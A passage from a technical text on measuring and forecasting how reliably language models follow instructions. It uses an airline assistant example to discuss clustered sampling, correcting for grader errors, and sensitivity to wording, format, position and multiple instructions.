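where ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. Repeated trials are the extreme case, in which all members of a group are the same prompt. There, ρ = τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). In the earlier example this is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44, so ten trials per prompt multiply the variance by 5 and the standard error by 2.2. That is the step from 0.013 to 0.030.

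Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates, counting a correct answer as a success. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points for 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed about as narrow, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

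The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the design effect predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The actual ratio was about 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the limited supply of templates. A sample of 100 used up much of the pool, which made its score steadier than the simple formula predicts. A fuller formula that accounted for this predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio on held-out questions was 3.52.

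The loss of precision depends on ρ. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, and found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

If the groups are equally large, the airline can average the results within each group and treat the groups as its units. Miller gives a general formula for the clustered standard error, which was three times the naive one on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text. A small number of groups, though, gives little evidence about how much groups differ. Qiu's nominal 95% interval, made by resampling whole templates, had 85% coverage with ten templates, and a similar interval for tasks from a single project had 0%. Taking ρ from a pilot or from earlier results brought coverage to between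 93% and 98%.

### Errors by the grader

So far, every trial has had a correct verdict. Suppose instead that the grader fails a compliant output with probability a and passes a violation with probability b. The share of outputs that it passes is then, on average,

observed = μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)b.

With μ = 0.99 and a = b = 0.02, this is 0.9704. The airline would measure a failure rate of about 3% when the true rate is 1%. In 10,000 outputs, the grader would flag 98 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 compliant outputs, so about two in three reported failures would be false alarms. Running more trials would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not correct the grader's error.

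*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate, μ. If a grader wrongly fails a fraction a of good outputs and wrongly passes a fraction b of bad ones, the observed rate is too low when μ is above b/(a + b) and too high when μ is below it. With a = 10% and b = 30%, the observed rate is too high for every model with a true rate under 75% and too low for every model above that.

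A grader that misses most violations can make a poor assistant look excellent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that language-model graders catch roughly 20% of defect patterns in agents that carry out transactions. If such a grader never raised a false alarm and reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be about 50%. The paper offers this as a rough illustration, since it measured detection by type of defect and not by individual reply. The bound from the rule of three must likewise be divided by the share of violations the grader catches. If it catches one in five, zero reported failures in 300 trials puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 5%. If that share is unknown, the rule gives no bound.

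When a and b are known, solving the equation for μ removes the bias:

μ = (observed − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, (0.9704 − 0.02)/0.96 gives back 0.99. Epidemiologists know this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To estimate a and b, people label a calibration set of outputs that the grader has also judged, which adds uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) included that uncertainty in its result. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made a similar point, and the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the reviewed papers and redrawing both accuracy rates at random from their likely ranges.

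The correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, is small, because dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. At J = 0, the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about μ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large when it judged whether Gemma 3 had answered biology questions correctly, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.06 to 0.25). Dividing by 0.09 multiplies the numerator's uncertainty by about 11.

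When compliance rates are high, the corrected estimate can be imprecise even with a good grader. Suppose the airline estimates a from 100 compliant outputs. About one time in seven, the grader will get four or more of them wrong. With four errors, the estimate of a is 0.04 and the corrected compliance rate is 101%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points from this source alone, which is larger than the 1% failure rate the airline wants to measure. Even 5,000 labelled outputs would leave a standard error of 0.20 points. If people labelled 5,000 randomly chosen outputs and the airline ignored the grader, the standard error would be 0.14 points. It would take less labelling for people to read every output the grader flags, which removes the false alarms, and then a sample of those it passes, to look for missed violations.

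Lee and colleagues show that a and b can be measured once and reused when the mix of outputs changes, if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output complies. Fiedler's results suggest that this condition often fails. The same Mistral grader scored J = 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. On one of the study's two subjects, using one model's error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. The airline could have this problem without changing models, because a grader may be accurate on a clear "yes" but less accurate on "sure, whatever", which impatient customers probably say more often.

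Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the compliance rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rates on the full test and on that sample. The fraction shrinks when the grader is uninformative, so the estimate stays stable by relying more on the human labels. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the labelled sample and the test contain different mixes of outputs. The airline can address both concerns by drawing the outputs for labelling at random from the test it wants to correct, but it then needs new labels for each configuration.

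## How rewording an instruction changes compliance

The airline could write its rule as "Get the customer's confirmation before you change a booking" or as "Never change a booking that the customer has not confirmed". Both wordings require the same behaviour, but the assistant may be more likely to comply with one than the other. Testing one wording gives no direct evidence about the other.

### One requirement in many wordings

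Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* by requiring answers of exactly N words, a requirement that can be graded without interpretation. Their test suite, WISE, contains 100 short factual or explanatory requests, with N set to 5, 8, 10 or 12, and expresses the requirement in six ways. Thirteen models answered every prompt three times, and a program counted the words in the complete output. For each model, only the wording of the requirement changed.

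The main results cover eleven of the models. Zhan and colleagues set aside two Gemini models whose recorded answers averaged about three words whatever the target, possibly because the software that collected the answers lost part of the text.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
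| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Negation alone can't explain these differences. The double negative "Do not fail to" did as well as the positive form. One of the two "Avoid" sentences came within three points of the positive form, while the other scored more than 20 points below it.

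To separate negation from other features, Zhan and colleagues ran a second panel with nine models and two more positive wordings. The original positive form scored 54.9%. A longer version ("Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words") scored 48.2%. A version with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Compliance therefore depends on length and placement as well as negation.

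In both panels, all the wordings with the phrase "exactly N words", and no others, stayed within seven points of the original positive form. Models may have seen that phrase often in training. But the wordings also differ in other ways, so the experiment didn't isolate the phrase's effect.

The effect of a wording varies widely between models. In the second panel, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 83.0% of the time with the "Avoid" wording and only 35.7% with the positive wording that put the number last. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more often with that positive wording (21.7%) than with the "Avoid" wording (5.0%). Someone who knew only the average effect of each wording would have recommended the wrong one for Claude Opus 4.8.

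A third panel added four more wordings that told a model to avoid or exclude other lengths. All four scored below the positive form, which scored 49.2% in this panel. The lowest was "Use no word count except N", at 18.7%. With that wording, 9.3% of outputs had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% for the positive form. When asked to name the largest planet in five words, DeepSeek Chat answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" to the positive wording and "Jupiter" to the worst-scoring one.

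Ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain why models comply less with the odd wordings. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each wording required exactly N words, for each of the four targets. All 20 judgements were yes for both the positive form and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second. For "Use no word count except N", 18 of the 20 judgements were yes, so ambiguity might account for some of its 30.5-point loss but probably not most of it.

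### Summaries and rankings

WISE summarises compliance across a set of wordings by the mean rate, the lowest rate, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Here are the percentages for each panel, including three with other requirements.

| Requirement | Positive form | Mean | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly N words, six original wordings | 49.5 | 42.5 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| Exactly N words, length and placement panel | 54.9 | 43.4 | 33.8 | 21.1 |
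| Exactly N words, avoidance panel | 49.2 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 30.5 |
| Keyword exactly once | 77.4 | 59.0 | 44.3 | 33.2 |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4 | 85.3 | 80.6 | 8.8 |
| JSON with specified keys | 13.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 7.6 |

The mean and the worst case depend on which wordings the tester chose. The first and third rows use the same eleven models, tasks and requirement, but the mean is ten points lower in the third because five of its six wordings are about avoidance or exclusion. The table also averages rates over models, so the gap between wordings is larger for some models than it shows. In the avoidance panel, Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 80.7% to 24.0%, a gap of 57 points.

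Wording can also change which model ranks first. Zhan and colleagues ranked the eleven models under each wording in the avoidance panel and counted the pairs that changed order relative to the positive form. The wording "Use no word count except N" reversed 24.1% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. The other four wordings reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs.

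Some of these reversals would have happened without any rewording. Each model has two scores for the positive form, because it appeared in both the original panel and the avoidance panel. Five of the 55 pairs (9.1%) changed order between those two runs. The 24.1% is far above that, but the 7.4% is no more than running the same sentence twice would produce.

Models can also keep the same ranking when prompts are reworded. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how much more or less manipulative models were in bargaining and sales tasks when the prompt permitted manipulation instead of prohibiting it. A check planned in advance repeated the measurement with a formal and a conversational rewording of every prompt. The measured effects on one task were 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 for the three versions, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. These versions differ mainly in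 tone, whereas WISE deliberately includes awkward constructions.

### Other requirements

The size of the wording effect depends on the requirement. In the keyword test, a given word had to appear exactly once. Across six models, compliance was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. Compliance was lower with the negative wordings mostly because models left the word out altogether. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%.

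The wording had a smaller effect when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. A model that misses its target length by a word or two can still be within that range. Compliance was 89.4% with the positive wording, 85.8% with the prohibition and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording, and the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

For JSON output, the order was reversed, with 13.1% for the positive wording, 16.1% for the prohibition and 20.6% for "avoid". Most failures came from output that the program couldn't parse, for example because the model wrapped valid JSON in formatting marks. Zhan and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the requirement, but the increase from the positive wording to "avoid" comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. The average of the other five models fell slightly, from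 14.3% to 13.7%.

The effect of a prohibition also depends on what the model would have done without it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested an instruction not to use a particular word. The word still appeared in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. The prohibition still helped in the second group, since the word would otherwise have appeared at least 80% of the time. But a tester who tried it only on prompts where the word was unlikely would have forecast a violation rate far below 44%.

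Making an instruction stricter can raise or lower compliance, and the effect varies by model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested this with system prompts that set a constraint and users who asked for something that would break it, counting responses as compliant if they kept to the system prompt. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with a simple constraint to 93.2% with a stricter one, then fell to 85.0% with the strictest. At the last step, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. These versions are not exact paraphrases, because each is more explicit than the last, but a developer trying to improve compliance would make the same kind of edit. The developer would need to test each edit on their own model.

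### Ten related prompts per test case

WISE changes one sentence and holds the rest of the prompt fixed. Dong and colleagues took a broader approach, using prompts that are similar in the way different users' requests might be. They began with a pilot that turned 48 IFEval prompts about length into templates. They filled in each template with every combination of "at least", "at most" or "around" and a multiple of ten from 50 to 800 words, which made 10,944 prompts.

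Qwen3-8B's success rate varied erratically as the number in the instruction changed. Replacing "at most 600" with "at most 610" could make many cases fail because the model wrote different answers, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

The full benchmark, IFEval++, is the test on which GPT-5 scored about 78%. Each case has ten related prompts, made up of an original IFEval prompt and nine "cousins", three of each of the following types.

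- Rephrasing keeps the task and the constraint but changes the words.
- Distractor addition adds a compatible constraint that the grader ignores, such as a paragraph format.
- Reconfiguration alters the constraint or the task. A request for at least 400 words might become a request for around 450.

A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and another model checked them for errors with the grading code in its prompt, because a single impossible cousin would make the whole test case impossible to pass. When Dong and colleagues planted errors in 900 prompts, the checker caught 898. They also repaired some of IFEval's original prompts, including one that required the model to repeat a text containing commas without using commas.

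The score for one test case with k related prompts is

reliable@k = 1 if all k outputs comply, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average over test cases. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on IFEval. Dong and colleagues ran each prompt once with greedy decoding and required every constraint in the prompt to pass IFEval's strict check.

All 46 models scored lower on reliable@10 than on accuracy. The relative drop ranged from 18.3% for GPT-5 to 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also differed between the two metrics. For example, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on accuracy and seventh on reliable@10.

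The type of constraint made a large difference. For six of the stronger models, average compliance with an instruction to answer entirely in capitals was 79.7%, but only 38.7% of such cases passed on all ten prompts. For an instruction to add a title, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%.

### How much of the drop comes from wording

The requirement of ten passes could account for part or all of GPT-5's drop. Suppose that all ten prompts in a test case have the same compliance probability p, and that the model's average p over test cases is 0.959, as for GPT-5. If every test case has p = 0.959 and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten comply is

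0.959¹⁰ = 0.658.

At the other extreme, the model always complies on 95.9% of the test cases and never on the rest, so reliable@10 is also 95.9% and there is no drop. Any other distribution of p across test cases gives a score between these two extremes. GPT-5's reliable@10 of 78.4% is in that range, so we can't conclude from the drop alone that rewording changed anything.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this problem, because any edit to the prompt can change the model's output. If the model would comply 90% of the time under sampling whatever the wording, then perhaps one in ten greedy outputs will fail, and a test with ten prompts could well include a failure. This could explain what happened in the pilot when 600 became 610.

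Dong and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much repetition alone contributes. They ran each original IFEval prompt ten times on each of four models at temperature 1 and computed pass^10, the share of prompts the model complied with in all ten trials.

| Model | Accuracy | Same prompt, all ten pass | Ten related prompts, all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
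| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For Llama, repeating the same prompt accounts for 6.5 of the 21.1 points lost. For the three Qwen models, it accounts for between 52% and 58% of the loss. These figures are rough because the repeated trials used temperature 1, while the related prompts used greedy decoding.

Wording doesn't explain all of the remaining loss either, because two thirds of the cousins are more than paraphrases. A reconfiguration can change "at least 400 words" to the harder "around 450 words", and a distractor gives the model something extra to do. Dong and colleagues also report reliable@4 for each type, based on the original prompt and its three cousins of that type. Llama scored 88.9% with rephrasings, 80.0% with distractors and 80.6% with reconfigurations. Three rephrasings lowered its score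 by only about three points, while three cousins of either other type lowered it by about 12. GPT-5's scores followed the same order, at 90.4%, 86.5% and 88.7%.

Ordinary rephrasing thus appears to reduce compliance much less than the worst wordings in WISE. The two results are compatible because the rephrasings in IFEval++ are fluent sentences that usually state the requirement directly, such as "the post should be at least 400 words long", and few people would ever write "Use no word count except 5". Many of IFEval's constraints are also easier than hitting an exact word count.

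### Remedies tested on IFEval++

Dong and colleagues tried to predict which prompts a model would follow, so that a service could choose a better wording before sending a prompt. Asking the model for its confidence worked barely better than chance. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations did better, but the researchers judged it far from reliable.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered its reliable@10. Fine-tuning it on new cousins of IFEval prompts raised that score from 34.8% to more than 45%. The training set excluded exact copies of test prompts but could still contain very similar ones, so the improvement may not carry over to other instructions.

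Letting models reason for longer usually helped, especially GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B worse. A system prompt encouraging better instruction-following didn't help.

The most effective remedy was rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and a program keeps one that passes the check. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B exceeded Llama's 71.0%, the best score of any open model without this method. The gains levelled off at around 12 answers.

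Allowing several attempts per prompt makes it much more likely that every prompt gets a compliant answer. Suppose each answer complies with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With one attempt per prompt, the chance that all ten prompts get a compliant answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With three attempts, each prompt gets at least one compliant answer with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and all ten do so with probability 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%.

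Rejection sampling needs a grader that can run before the answer takes effect. The airline could check for a customer's "yes" before it carries out a tool call that changes a booking, and make the assistant try again if there isn't one. Any violation the grader misses will still get through, such as when it mistakenly accepts "sure, whatever" as a "yes".

### Fix the wording or sample it

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's 1973 concept of the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to tests of language models. The fallacy is drawing general conclusions from a few particular words. In Clark's illustration, one experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds a significant difference between the two kinds of word. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Testing more people can't resolve the conflict, because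 each result is about the words the experimenter happened to choose.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by forecasting compliance only for one exact wording. This works for the airline's system prompt because the airline writes it and every conversation uses the same text. If someone later edits the sentence, the airline has to measure compliance again.

The airline may want to try several wordings first and keep the best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the best prompt often changed from one evaluation to the next on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, where success means a correct answer. Even with 200 examples, the most frequent winner typically came first in no more than 60% of the evaluations. The winner's score also tends to be higher than its true rate. If ten wordings all have a true rate of 90% and the airline tests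 each in 100 independent trials, the best of them will score about 94% on average. The airline should therefore measure the chosen wording again on new conversations.

If the forecast has to cover wordings that the forecaster doesn't control, such as customers' requests, the test wordings should be sampled at random from those people will use. A test of 300 conversations with a single wording then has a sample size of one for wording. The calculation has to treat each wording as a unit, just as the earlier formulas treated each prompt.

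GPT-5.5's results in the avoidance panel show how much this can matter. With the positive wording, it complied in 63.7% of 300 responses. Treating those responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 69%, but four of the other five wordings scored below 58%. Across all six, the mean is 52.2% and the standard deviation s is 12.3 points. If the six were random draws from a roughly normal distribution of wordings, a 95% prediction interval for one new wording would be

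52.2 ± 2.57 × s × √(1 + 1/6),

or about 18% to 86%. (The 2.57 comes from the t distribution, which allows for having estimated s from only six wordings.) Of course, they were not random draws, since Zhan and colleagues wrote most of them to test avoidance and exclusion. A sample of what users really type would probably have a higher mean and a narrower range, but one wording gives no information about how wide that range is.

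The airline could take customers' wordings from its chat logs. Without logs, testers can write paraphrases. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) did this for a purchasing agent, using 24 rewordings of the user's standing instruction and a separate set of "placebo" edits that changed only details irrelevant to whether the agent was authorised to buy. If the placebos change the agent's behaviour as much as the paraphrases do, the differences between paraphrases are not evidence that phrasing matters.

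Measuring the effect of wording also requires more than one run per wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single output per prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with sampling noise, which can make wording look more important than it is. Suppose the airline runs 20 wordings ten times each, and the assistant's true compliance rate is 90% for all of them. The measured rates will still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and some wordings will probably score 100% while others score 80% or less. To estimate how much the true rates vary between wordings, the airline has to subtract this sampling variance, p(1 − p)/10, from the variance of the measured rates.

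## How format, position and other instructions change compliance

Once the airline has worded its confirmation rule, it can put the rule in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, near the top or bottom of the system prompt, alone or among 80 others. These choices don't change what the rule requires, but they change the prompt x, so they can change p(x).

### Separators, casing and field labels

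A typical test prompt labels its parts, for example with "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" where the model should reply. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that varies how such a prompt looks but keeps its words. It changes the separator after each label, the capitalisation of the labels, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options.

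"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification tasks, with solved examples in each prompt. It measured how often the models chose the right answer, not how often they obeyed a rule. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra examples didn't eliminate the gaps.

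No format worked well for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, it lost by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

Running every format on every item would take a lot of compute, so Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which searches for the best and worst formats. It keeps a Beta distribution for each format's accuracy, draws a random value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of items. It then updates that format's distribution and repeats, so promising formats get most of the runs. Half the runs go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. For GPT-3.5, FormatSpread found a median accuracy gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst of 320 formats.

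The gap between the best and worst formats can't shrink as a tester adds formats, so a figure from ten formats isn't comparable with one from 320. The gap also gives no information about a typical format. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 open-source models with between 136 and 259 templates per task, varying the wording as well as the layout. It recommends instead the average score over many templates for judging a model's robustness, and the score on each model's best template for a developer choosing a model to build on. The airline can choose the best template for its own system prompt, but not for the messages that customers type.

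### Evidence from newer models

*Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint by Eliav (2026), tests compliance more directly by giving five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as required words and paragraph counts. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models. Eliav formatted the rules as markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), plain text, prose or a table, and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message.

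No model reliably did better with markdown, and the larger Qwen model reliably did better with plain text. With 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message affected compliance at least as much as the layout did for four of the five models. Some models did better with the rules in the system prompt and others did worse, so advice about placement doesn't transfer between models.

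In a second experiment, Eliav asked models for facts from a long document, using the same four layouts. Accuracy stayed near its maximum until the document reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between layouts. A layout that makes no difference in a short test can therefore greatly affect accuracy near the limit of what a model can handle.

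*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five families of wrappers, meaning text placed around a question to request a particular output format. Across 140,000 outputs from four models, some models were much more sensitive to the wrapper than others. The index measures accuracy separately from parseability, the share of outputs that a program can read, because a wrapper can reduce one without reducing the other.

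Asking for an output format also adds an instruction. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requests for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially lowered reasoning and writing scores in open-weight models, while most recent closed-weight models lost little or nothing. None of these three studies repeats the 2023 experiment on current models, so they don't show how much the original effect has shrunk.

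### Estimating a distribution over formats

Suppose the airline has 100 possible layouts for its system prompt and 300 test conversations. Running each combination once would take 30,000 runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the full results from a small part of those runs.

1. Choose the cells to run. PromptEval repeatedly picks one of the layouts with the fewest runs, then pairs it with one of the least-used conversations that it hasn't yet met. With 600 runs, each layout gets six and each conversation gets two.
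2. Run each chosen cell once, and record Y = 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation.
3. Fit a model with one term for each layout, θᵢ, and one for each conversation, βⱼ:

   Pr(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

A higher θ means a more favourable layout, and a higher β means a more difficult conversation. Fitting the model finds the values that make the observed results most probable. The forecaster then fills each empty cell with the model's probability and averages each row, using the real result wherever there is one. Sorting the 100 row averages gives their quantiles. The median describes a typical layout, and the 5% quantile describes a poor one.

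The model comes from educational testing, where θ is a pupil's ability and β is the difficulty of an exam question. It corrects for luck in which conversations each layout is tested on in step 1. If the airline just averaged the results, a layout that happened to be tested on six hard conversations would look worse than it is.

Here are the predictions for two layouts and two conversations.

| Layout | Easy conversation (β = −1) | Hard conversation (β = 1) |
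|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% |
| B (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% |

Changing from A to B lowers compliance by 7 points on the easy conversation and 23 on the hard one. This is consistent with Eliav's long documents, where layout mattered most once the task became difficult.

Six runs are still very few for estimating a separate term for each layout. Better versions of PromptEval calculate θ from features of the layout, such as its colons and line breaks, or from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text. Runs on one layout can then improve the estimates for similar layouts. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 200 runs (about 1.15% of the full table) were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles needed more. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, PromptEval estimated quantiles over 100 templates with the number of runs needed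 to test two templates in full.

The model assumes no interaction between layout and conversation, so if layout A beats layout B on one conversation, it must beat B on all of them. A table layout that reduces compliance only when a customer has several bookings would break this assumption. The layout's estimated average might still be roughly right, but the predictions for individual conversations would be wrong. Polo and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge on the true distribution requires this model to be correct.

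PromptEval also treats the result of a single run as the value for a combination, so it can't distinguish a combination where the model always complies from one where it complies half the time and happened to comply in that run. It covers only the layouts in the pool, and Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the pool is now the main difficulty.

The method is more useful for compliance rates in the middle of the range, like those on the benchmarks that Polo and colleagues used, than for very high rates. If the assistant complies 99% of the time, 600 runs will contain about six violations, which is far too few to tell 100 layouts apart.

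### Sensitivity created by scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from grading methods that mark valid answers wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored each model in two ways. The first used conventional rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer from a fixed place. The second asked another language model whether the response matched the correct answer.

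On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. This is relevant to the FormatSpread results because Sclar and colleagues' main score also used the probabilities of the answer options.

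Results on the MATH benchmark show that the problem is poor rules rather than the use of rules. The benchmark's scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its scores were about as stable across templates as those the language model gave.

Even when the average is stable across templates, results on individual questions can change. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, that share was only 52%. Someone forecasting p(x) for one prompt therefore has to account for the template, though someone forecasting the average could perhaps ignore it.

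When a program checks compliance, the objection holds only if the program rejects an output that satisfies the instruction, as IFEval's strict score does when the required closing sentence is bolded. Word counts are much less prone to such errors. Zhan and colleagues found an 18-point drop when they moved the required number to the end of the sentence. Scoring can't explain that drop, because a nine-word answer fails an eight-word requirement however it is phrased.

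JSON failures are harder to classify. If a model wraps valid JSON in formatting marks, the failure is real when the output goes to software that can't parse it, but only an artefact of the check when a person will read it. The check should match how the output will be used.

The airline can test for artefacts by having people read a sample of failures from each layout. Suppose true compliance is 95% under two layouts and the grader never passes a violation. If it wrongly fails 2% of compliant outputs under one layout and 20% under the other, the measured rates will be 93% and 76%.

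Grading with a language model instead of the program can introduce a larger error in the opposite direction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports a comparison from *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada and colleagues, 2025), which gave models up to ten IFEval instructions at once. With ten instructions, 21.3% of responses satisfied all of them when graded by a program, and 65.7% when graded by a language model. A grader that lenient could miss the violations in two layouts and make both look equally good.

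The format of the grader's prompt can also affect its judgements. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and asked it to compare four models. The ranking of the four changed in 36% of the versions. GPT-4o-mini had to judge quality, which is less clear-cut than matching an answer to a reference, as the grader did in Hua and colleagues' tests.

### Several instructions at once

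If a prompt contains m instructions and the model follows instruction i with probability pᵢ, the product rule gives the chance that one output satisfies them all:

Pr(all m) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, and failures on different instructions are independent, it will follow all ten in about 60% of outputs (0.95¹⁰). That rate would be 95% if all ten failures always happened in the same outputs, and 50% if no output ever failed more than one instruction.

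A forecaster who measures each instruction separately also assumes that its compliance rate stays the same when the prompt contains other instructions. Harada and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-4o on 15 types of instruction one at a time. It always gave a title when asked, but met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Multiplying the rates for a typical set of ten gives about a 34% chance of following all of them, well above the 21.3% that Kutomanov quotes. The comparison is loose because Kutomanov doesn't say which model produced that figure.

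*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which measures compliance with each instruction when it is given alongside others. Its 4,000 prompts ask for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts, and each includes between one and 20 instructions from a list of 21. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rate averaged 92.8% across the 21 instructions, ranging from 60.2% for meeting a reading-ease target to 100% for placing a marker at the start of the text.

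Compliance depends heavily on the choice of instructions. Under the product rule, Claude's ten highest compliance rates multiply to 97% and its ten lowest to 18%. A forecast based only on the number of instructions would be the same for both sets. Models also differ in which instructions they follow poorly. When asked to organise text into dashed lists, Llama-3.3-70B did so 98.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 8B did so 7.0% of the time.

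These rates are generous because the grader gives partial scores and counts any score of one half or more as compliance. Purpura and colleagues score a whole prompt by the average share of instructions followed, and they don't report how often a response satisfied every instruction. A model that followed nine of the ten instructions in every response would score 90% without ever complying fully.

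MOSAIC provides evidence against independence. For nearly every model, meeting the reading-ease target correlated negatively with including required keywords, presumably because the keywords made the text harder to read. For Qwen3 8B, using the start marker and producing JSON output had a correlation of −0.53, since text before the JSON makes it invalid, but for Claude the correlation was +0.63. A forecaster can't calculate a joint rate from these correlations, though, because they must have been computed from partial scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a correlation of 0.92 for a pair of instructions, one of which it passed every time, and a constant pass/fail result can't correlate with anything.

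Conflicts become more likely as the number of instructions grows, because ten instructions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested up to ten instructions and identified conflict as an important reason that compliance declines as instructions are added. They also built a tool that scores the conflict in a set of instructions, so that developers can see how much an extra instruction might reduce compliance.

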